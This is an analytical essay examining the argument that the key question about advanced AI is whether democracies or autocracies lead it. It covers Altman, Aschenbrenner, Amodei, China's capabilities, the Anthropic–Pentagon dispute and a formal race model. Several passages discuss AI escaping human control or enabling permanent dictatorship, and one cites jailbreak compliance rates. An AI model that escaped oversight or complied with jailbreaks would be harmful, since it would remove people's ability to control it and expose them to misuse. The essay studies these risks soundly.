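# Democratic versus authoritarian AI: the argument that the key question is who leads

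## What the framing says and where it came from

"Democratic AI" refers to a future in which the United States and its allies lead artificial intelligence, and "authoritarian AI" to one in which states such as China and Russia do. The framing behind these labels is that the decisive question about advanced AI is whether democracies or authoritarian states lead it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, contrasted the two futures in an opinion article in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024.

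In *Who will control the future of AI?*, Altman presented a choice between two futures. In one, the United States and allied nations advance an AI that spreads its benefits and opens access to them. In the other, nations and movements that do not share their values use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. Each future pairs a leader with a way of behaving, so the choice leaves out a world in which the United States leads but keeps the benefits for itself, and a world in which nobody leads by much.

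In this debate, a lead is the gap between one country's AI and another's, which analysts usually measure in months between comparable models. Altman thought the United States had a lead and could lose it. He predicted that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, would hoard the scientific, medical and educational gains to strengthen their own rule. He also expected them to force companies, including American ones, to hand over user data, and to find new ways to spy on their own citizens or build cyberweapons to use on other countries. He gave little evidence of what such governments want beyond a remark by Vladimir Putin and a Chinese target for 2030, both from 2017.

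He then asked for four things. The first was security good enough to stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with a copy run it. The second was infrastructure, which he called "destiny", by which he meant far more power plants and compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. He also wanted investment in researchers and engineers. The third was "commercial diplomacy", meaning clear rules on foreign investment and on export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines to named countries. These rules would also settle which chips, data and code could be housed in data centres abroad. As part of this diplomacy, he wanted developers in the coalition's countries to have easy access to open-source models.

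Retellings tend to leave out part of the fourth step. Altman asked for new international norms on developing and deploying AI, with a particular focus on safety and a role for poorer countries, and wrote that this "will require us to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, Ma's (2024) summary for *Fortune*, mentions the norms but not the dialogue with China. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* also omits the dialogue, but quotes his two models for a global body, the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. Neither account mentions his idea that countries committed to "democratic AI protocols" could draw on a common fund to expand their own computing capacity. Readers mostly remember the article's choice between democratic and authoritarian AI rather than its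 plan for talking to China.

### First reactions

The earliest critics objected to Altman's proposals but largely left his picture of the world unchallenged. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety law, replied the same day in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. He agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but called the safety proposals "vaporware", the industry's word for a product that is announced but never shipped. He argued that Altman wanted no immediate regulation, only investment that would help his business and an international organisation at some distant date. Green-Lowe did not dispute that America should lead, but he wanted a debate that included Congress and the public about how it could lead on safety.

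GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* treated the article as lobbying, similar to Altman's earlier efforts but more detailed. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the outlet that Altman wanted to position AI as a "national champion", as every young technology sector does when it hopes for subsidies. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the article didn't address the climate impact of the data centres' electricity demand. She also found it ironic that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI when, in her view, OpenAI had stolen that data from the people who created it. A self-interested argument can still be sound, but Altman's interest is a reason to check each step of the argument separately from the policies he asks for.

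### From 2017 to 2021

The Chinese target comes from a plan that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. As translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) in *Full Translation*, the plan has three stages: keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Altman's paraphrase, that China aims to be the global leader by then, is fair. But the State Council thought China was behind. It listed a lack of original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and a shortage of top talent. It also called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. The grounds for worry are in a different passage, where the council hopes that AI will help the authorities to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner"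 and so maintain social stability.

Selective quotation has distorted Putin's remark more. Speaking to students at the start of the Russian school year in September 2017, he said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Fortune (2017) pointed out that some outlets had presented this as a Russian plan for conquest. In the Associated Press translation, Putin added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and that Russia would share its know-how if it came out ahead. Even if readers doubt that promise, his full remark was closer to a warning about monopoly than to a threat. Altman left out the part about monopoly and sharing.

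In 2021 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote in Project Syndicate that AI underpins a contest of values between democracy and authoritarianism. He was also chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an official, bipartisan US body of fifteen members that published its final report that year. In the report's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "the AI competition is also a values competition" and that America must win it against China, whose use of AI for surveillance and repression they called a chilling precedent. The commission proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition of allies that would develop technology according to democratic norms and offer other countries an alternative to Chinese digital infrastructure. It also wanted regular high-level talks with Beijing, VentureBeat reported.

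The commission had made most of Altman's argument three years before his article, including the parts about a coalition and dialogue. It was, if anything, less sure of its own side than he was. Schmidt and Work warned that technology had already fuelled extremism at home, so nobody should assume future advances would favour democracy. They also worried that only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to afford the largest breakthroughs.

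The stakes grew between 2021 and 2024. Altman compared AI to electricity and the internet, but others who make the argument have more powerful systems in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes of superintelligence, AI far beyond human experts in nearly all intellectual work. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" for a system that is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run in millions of copies. Such systems raise the problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, so that people stay in control of it. Altman's article mentions safety, but not the possibility that the leading country might lose control of the AI it builds.

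### Three meanings of "democratic AI"

When OpenAI launched a programme in 2025 to promote "democratic AI" abroad, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted "plenty of disagreement" over what the term meant. It can mean AI that a company builds in a democracy. It can mean AI under democratic government, so that voters, legislatures and courts have the final say on how people develop and use it. It can also describe how the system behaves, such as whether it answers honestly about those in power and refuses to help them persecute anyone.

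Altman used all three in one short article. He wrote that democratic AI is ahead because the American political system has empowered American companies, which is a point about where the technology comes from. His hopes for a body like ICANN, with representatives from around the world, concern who decides. His phrase "exporting the values that the technology upholds" is about how the technology behaves. This looseness is a problem because the three often don't occur together.

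Chinese developers release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls these models unavoidable in the global market. In August 2026, BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reported that four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese and that Siemens and other European firms had been experimenting with Chinese models in their own systems. According to Reuters, Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, said the models were cheap and easy to customise, and that he saw "no disadvantages" in using them to train the company's models for industrial automation.

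A Chinese model that a firm runs on a server in Munich is authoritarian AI by place of origin. It is fairly democratic in how it is governed, because German and European law apply to what the firm does with it and the Chinese government cannot switch it off. How it behaves depends on the model and on who has altered it since its release. R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, evades questions about Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. The Spanish firm Multiverse Computing (2025) says that it found and removed this censorship while compressing the model. If so, the compressed model will discuss Tiananmen even though it is Chinese in origin. Such topics seldom come up in a factory, but some Western research organisations also warn that relying on Chinese models carries security risks, which removing the censorship does not address.

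American executives disagree about what follows from this framing. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Amodei asked for tighter controls on the chips and distillation (training one model on the output of a stronger one) that help China produce powerful open-weight models, but did not ask for a ban. A day later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose concern is concentrated power in any country, described wide access to superintelligence as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments.

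The United Arab Emirates is the harder case for the label because OpenAI itself applied it there. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres abroad and supply local versions of ChatGPT to governments that want "democratic AI" (OpenAI, 2025). It defines this as AI that protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles. Its three examples, which do not include elections, are that people decide for themselves how to work with AI, governments do not use it to increase their control, and companies compete in an open market. In a companion paper on its approach to security, OpenAI refers to a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI".

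The first partner was the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, ChatGPT for the whole country and Emirati investment in American data centres, all under a programme "rooted in democratic values". Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 18 points out of 100 for freedom and rates it Not Free. The state bans political parties, and seven hereditary rulers ultimately hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority. The firm leading the project, G42, belongs to the sphere of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American chips, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Because of the Iranian attacks, officials now plan to spread the project's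 later phases across the country, while the first goes ahead.

How the system will behave there is less clear. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was helping to tune a ChatGPT for the Emirati government to local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who worked on it said that the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. On the same day, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) said that no deployment may serve persecution or mass surveillance, that localisation may change tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and that ChatGPT must tell users when the law has made it leave something out. But the promises about facts and omissions cover products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, so they may not apply to the version Albergotti's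 sources described, which was for the government's own use.

A defender can argue that an autocracy using American AI systems, with red lines, is better than the same autocracy using Chinese ones. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made roughly that case to Axios, saying that the world is about to choose and that much of it should build on the democratic side. This is reasonable as strategy, but "democratic" then means siding with Washington, and the people of Abu Dhabi get no more say than before.

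### Are the companies democratic?

The third case is a company within a democracy. A company in San Francisco may train its models to behave well, but the public doesn't vote on what it builds or when it releases it. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* angrily criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for invoking democracy against China while asking nobody's consent for a technology that their own chief executives think could kill everyone. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a governance board, but no such board came about. The essay also claims that voters would probably end the whole enterprise, which goes beyond its evidence. In the Pew survey it cites, half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but people can be concerned without wanting to shut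 the laboratories.

The usual reply is that few companies in a democracy put their products to a vote, and none needs to, because companies answer to elected governments and courts. OpenAI (2026) used this argument to defend its agreement to supply the US defence department. It pointed to existing protections in American law and wrote that the only good path requires "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process". The US government does have real control over companies in some areas. For instance, it can use its power over exports to influence where OpenAI may deploy its technology.

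This reply does point to a difference from a one-party state, where citizens cannot vote out the people who supervise the laboratories. But its strength depends on the laws legislators have passed, and Green-Lowe complained in 2024 that Altman had asked for none. It also depends on the health of the democracy. In its 2026 survey, Freedom House cut the American score by three points to 81. No country in its Free category fell further, though 81 is still far above 18.

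### The argument in six premises

Of the three meanings, the framing needs democratic government most. Its fear is of rulers whom nobody can remove, and neither a developer's address nor a chatbot's good manners settles who can remove them. Altman stated some of the steps from that fear to his conclusion and left others implicit; Aschenbrenner and Amodei have argued for several of them at length. In full, the argument runs:

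1. The country that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it overpower every rival.
2. An autocracy with that advantage could make its rule permanent and extend it to other countries.
3. An autocracy, in practice China, is close enough to take the lead.
4. Democracies would use the lead better than an autocracy would.
5. A lead makes AI development safer, because a country with no rival at its heels can afford to take care.
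6. Who leads therefore comes before other questions about AI.

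## Would it matter which kind of state leads?

### A decisive advantage

The claim that a lead in AI would let one country overpower every rival comes mainly from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on superintelligence. He compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least matched the coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, and had had plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

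Aschenbrenner extends the Iraq comparison to AI by imagining billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, inventing weapons day and night. He expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, one year would bring more progress than ten ordinary years, so a country two or three years ahead would have roughly the coalition's advantage over Iraq. Aschenbrenner himself puts the lead needed at one to three years. He adds that a few months might be enough if progress is very fast, because months could then separate human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that escaped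 sabotage.

Dario Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that each generation of AI can help to design and train the next, so the country in front may pull away and become hard to catch. A year earlier, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he described two worlds that might exist by 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of advanced chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. If it could not, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

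One difficulty is that leads are measured in months, and the advantage this gives depends on how much progress was made in those months. A three-month lead means that the follower can do now what the leader could do three months ago. The United States is already months ahead of China and plainly cannot overpower it. Aschenbrenner's claim is about a lead held during an explosive burst of progress, so people who doubt that burst have no reason to accept the claim.

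So far the self-reinforcing loop has not produced a runaway leader, at least among models the public can use. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. By January 2026 AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and, he wrote, substantially speeding up its work on new systems. Yet by December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind. The two gaps were measured differently, and companies may have much stronger models that they have not released. Followers can also catch up by copying. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, complains that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by distilling American models, and Aschenbrenner feared that they would simply steal the weights.

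A country with a better model still has to turn it into military power. The coalition of 1991 already had its advanced weapons in the field, with trained crews, and had bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison doesn't show whether a technological lead beats a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down. In his scenario, robot factories build the drones and interceptors, so it requires an industrial boom as well as advanced software, and China is strong in industry. Amodei himself thought that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. If he is right, better AI does not settle the contest by itself. Anthropic now warns against calling the competition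 a race, since that suggests a finish line, and accepts that a country with slightly weaker AI could come out ahead by putting it to use faster.

Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would let a state overcome nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly the whole arsenal at once, without a rehearsal, because a few surviving missiles can still destroy cities. Amodei makes a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's "complete dominance". He says only that he is not sure the deterrent would hold, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. He also raises the possibility of a takeover through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear point at which a nuclear response would make sense. These are good reasons to take precautions in case deterrence fails.

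A modest version of the premise has better evidence. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model before anyone else would have a serious but probably temporary advantage, because it could break into a great many systems until its rivals patched them or caught up.

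### Rule without enforcers

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit. Aschenbrenner describes a robotic army and police force that obey one leader perfectly, which would end the risk of coups and uprisings and could make a dictatorship permanent for the first time in history. Amodei lists four tools that worry him most:

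- fully autonomous weapons, such as swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and also follow every citizen around;
- surveillance by AI that reads the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright;
- propaganda from personal AI agents that get to know people over years and use that knowledge to shape their opinions;
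- strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", which could plan a ruler's diplomacy and wars and make the other three tools more effective.

"Permanent" is a strong word for such a dictatorship. It would need machines that obey perfectly, and Aschenbrenner himself expects that making superhuman AI trustworthy will pose new technical problems. A ruler who automated the army before solving them would replace the risk of a coup by generals with the risk of one by machines. Even obedient machines wouldn't settle who gives the orders when the ruler dies or when two factions both have the passwords. Still, a regime doesn't have to last forever to do enormous harm. The argument seems right that if machines replace soldiers, who can refuse to shoot, the citizens of a dictatorship lose one of their few protections.

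An American lead might protect Taiwan or Japan from conquest, but by itself it would do very little for people in Xinjiang. Amodei considers a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have strong AI, none can conquer the others, and each represses its own people. The Chinese government doesn't need the best model to read its citizens' messages, and if China is three months behind, it gets each new tool only three months late. In Xinjiang, according to Anthropic, state security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

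Amodei answers that a coalition of democracies with the upper hand in AI could contain autocracies and limit what they do with it. He also wants to deny China chips and the machines that make them, which he considers the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He sees no sense in selling Beijing the tools to build a totalitarian state. This second proposal offers Chinese citizens more than the first, because having fewer chips would limit how much AI their government can use on them. But its effect depends on how much compute Beijing has, and very little on a gap of a few months between the best models.

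### How close is China?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how many days open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

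Such figures fluctuate. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October, the day the model came out, that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had given it 55 points. OpenAI's and Google's models at the time scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Six weeks later the Kimi model was three months behind again.

These figures also measure something slightly different from China's distance behind America, because they compare open-weight models with closed ones. Some open-weight models are American, including Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on Raschka's count, well behind Kimi. Anthropic reports that some Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary. The figures also cover only public models. If an American or Chinese laboratory has something much stronger that it has not released, no published index will include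 it, though that case matters most for a decisive advantage.

Benchmark scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on the chips they can buy, so its choice of numbers deserves some suspicion, but Moonshot's troubles also suggest that China is short of computing power. Aschenbrenner thought China could make good enough chips and that electricity would be the main constraint, which would favour China because it had built about as much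 generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. So far, chips have held China back more than electricity has.

The argument also depends on China wanting the lead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen once the Communist Party "wakes up" to the prospect of human-level AI, but he admitted that it might never mobilise. Beijing's published plans give more attention to using AI than to building superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative is a programme for spreading AI through the economy and the state, and the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) has the same emphasis. These priorities suggest that the government wants more productive factories and offices, and they would be odd if it expected the first country to reach superintelligence to rule the rest.

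Anthropic reads Beijing's aims differently. It points to the tens of billions of dollars that the state has put into AI and chips, and to Chinese military strategists who see AI as the way to catch up with American forces and then pass them. The People's Liberation Army is already buying commercial systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is good evidence that China wants AI for war, but not that it is racing to build superintelligence, since an army can want better drones without expecting a decisive advantage from them. The two readings are compatible, and together they describe a close rival that is short of chips and keen to use AI everywhere, including in its army. It is less clear that this rival is about to take the lead. In May 2026, Anthropic itself estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead.

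### Whose hands are better?

Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". Any government with superintelligence will make mistakes, some of them terrible, and a system with elections, competition and room for dissent is more likely to notice and reverse them. A dictator could make one set of beliefs permanent. Someone who dislikes a great deal about the United States can accept this argument, because it depends only on Americans being able to change course, not on their values being superior.

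The weakness of this argument is that AI may also damage the means by which democracies correct their own mistakes. Aschenbrenner thinks that anyone who holds the power AI provides will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. Among the holders of AI power that worry him, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of other autocracies with large data centres and AI companies like his own. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but many of these work because repression takes a lot of people, and AI tools need very few. Amodei proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely. He would allow autonomous weapons, but only with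 great caution, because he fears that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

The American government tested that limit within weeks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that those who wrote existing law had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible.

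On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would name it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy or sabotage. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He added that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

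Two courts then disagreed. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable AI model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, rather than over the company's opinions, and that the president and the secretary should balance the risks. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still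 listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

It is hard to say which side stood for democratic AI here. The Pentagon answers to an elected president, whereas Amodei was not elected. If democratic AI means that elected officials have the final say, the appeals court's majority has a point. Yet the officials were demanding that a company give up its limits on surveillance of their own citizens, and a private contract stood in their way. The contract offered little protection because, according to the district court, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the military did with Claude.

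Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that this case shows error correction working. A company defied the government in public, sued it, won in one court and lost in the other, where a judge dissented. No Chinese company could expect to do the same. But correction has taken months and is unfinished, while the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else in an afternoon. If AI progress becomes as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, courts working at this speed would rule on systems several generations old. Freedom House's lower score for the United States in 2026 also suggests that the country's democratic checks still work but are weakening, which is a problem for an argument that rests on error correction.

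A more radical objection is that the argument compares states by the wrong trait. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues that authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own people, while other countries should ask whether it is aggressive. By that test, it considers the United States far more dangerous than China, citing the US wars in Vietnam and after 11 September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland by force.

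The distinction is a good one, and Amodei's essay doesn't address it. But the magazine goes too far when it calls China "a far more rational and trustworthy actor". China has spent recent decades as the weaker power, facing an American military that could stop it, so its restraint is poor evidence of how it would behave if nobody could stop it. Aschenbrenner notes that China openly aims to take a free neighbour, Taiwan, by force. Internal repression also matters in itself when it affects more than a billion people. The two traits are also connected, because voters and a free press can turn against a war, as Americans did over Vietnam, while a ruler who has automated both the police and the army doesn't need to fear opposition at home.

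That reply works better for Americans than for everyone else. The Vietnamese had no vote in American elections, and the correction came after years of war. Other states strong enough to resist American power have also checked it abroad. A decisive advantage would remove that check, whichever country held it.

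## Does a lead buy safety or speed up the race?

A country that is far enough ahead in AI can slow down without losing first place. Premise 5 rests on this, and Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for it in *Situational Awareness*. He expects the most dangerous period to come when AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, because researchers will then have to keep control of systems much smarter than they are. They might need to pause for six months, or move a large share of their compute from making models more capable to aligning them. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months and still be a year and a half ahead. With a two-month lead, it would end up four months behind, so Aschenbrenner expects it would keep racing.

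He considers a treaty with China "fanciful" because the gain from cheating would be too large. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would not have let either overpower the other. An agreement on superintelligence would be more like an agreement to keep no warheads, where the first to cheat wins. This argument depends on premise 1. If a lead of a few months is not decisive, cheating gains a country much less, and a treaty becomes easier to keep.

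Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would get non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting rules on safety and proliferation. But China would have to trust a promise from a country that, by his account, could overpower it at will. It would also have a strong reason to act before the United States gained that power. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least at first.

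Amodei proposed a similar plan, which he called the entente strategy, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the passage quoted by the MIT researcher Max Tegmark in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a coalition of democracies gets ahead by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It then offers the benefits of powerful AI to a widening group of countries that support its efforts to promote democracy, and keeps military superiority over those that do not. Eventually, even its worst adversaries are better off taking the bargain than fighting. The lead can be temporary, but Amodei hopes that the result might be an "eternal 1991". The passage treats a lead mainly as leverage, whereas Aschenbrenner treats it mainly as a reserve of time.

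In a policy paper of May 2026, Anthropic combines the two and calls for democracies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, through tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. It expects that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies will release models without proper testing and governments will hold back from regulating them. It also thinks a large lead would make Beijing more willing to talk about safety. As evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful, it reports that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer American developers on misuse, but they don't show whether those developers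 would use an extra year to be more careful.

### A race in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.

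A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. When e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ to overtake, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. Holding back is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's safety in equilibrium is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is bigger than the enmity. If the leader chose a safety level above Δ/e, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake.

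| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In this model, a lead of 1 equals the time a team could save by dropping every precaution. If full caution adds ten months, a two-month lead is 0.2 and a two-year lead is 2.4, which is enough for complete safety at any level of enmity the model allows. Aschenbrenner makes almost exactly this comparison. But if full caution adds ten years, even a two-year lead is only 0.2. How much safety a lead makes possible depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody knows.

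Halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. So American caution depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. Talk of "complete dominance" and of isolating adversaries can only make that victory look worse. Suppose a policy widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 62.5%. If enmity had risen only to 0.5, the same policy would have reduced the danger. Export controls probably widen the lead and raise enmity. Nobody has measured enmity, so we can't use the model to tell whether the controls help on balance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

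The model leaves out theft from the leader, attacks on it, and repeated races. It treats safety purely as a disadvantage, whereas Amodei says that careful practices have helped Anthropic recruit staff and pushed other companies to copy them. It also leaves out countries. The leader's caution depends on the gap to its nearest rival, which for an American company may well be in the same city. A two-year American lead over China would add very little caution if three American companies were a few weeks apart and nobody made them coordinate.

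### A race that nobody wins

Tegmark thinks the entente strategy is based on a mistake about what the winner would get. In an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but he calls a race to AI that matches people at essentially all mental work a "suicide race", because he expects companies to build such a system before anyone knows how to control it. If he is right, a lead would only determine which country built the uncontrolled AI. Premise 1 would fail because the AI would hold the advantage instead of the country, and premises 2 and 4 would no longer matter because no government, democratic or authoritarian, would control the AI.

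He would rather have governments encourage "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and hold back anything more general until its makers can prove it safe. Regulators already require numerical evidence of safety from jet engine makers, who must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. The United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and then coordinate. This partly avoids the problem Aschenbrenner sees with treaties, because neither side would be doing the other a favour.

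Proponents of a lead accept that people could lose control of AI, but they expect to prevent it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial part of its efforts to studying and reducing these risks, and that with the right choices people can make them "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. He adds that by racing to superintelligence to set an example on safety, Anthropic also draws others into the race.

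Proponents also reply that American restraint does not bind China. Tegmark's plan works only if Chinese leaders, too, believe that uncontrolled AI would threaten their rule. The economist Noah Smith accepts much of the worry about AI but thinks this step is missing. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he says somebody needs to make China "properly scared".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, challenges premise 3 by arguing that believing in a race can start one. If American officials believe that China is racing to superintelligence, they will restrict its chips and speed up their own companies. Chinese officials will conclude from this that the Americans expect to win something decisive, so they will start to race in earnest, which the Americans will take as proof that they were right. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington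 an AI race* supports the first half of this argument. It reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance.

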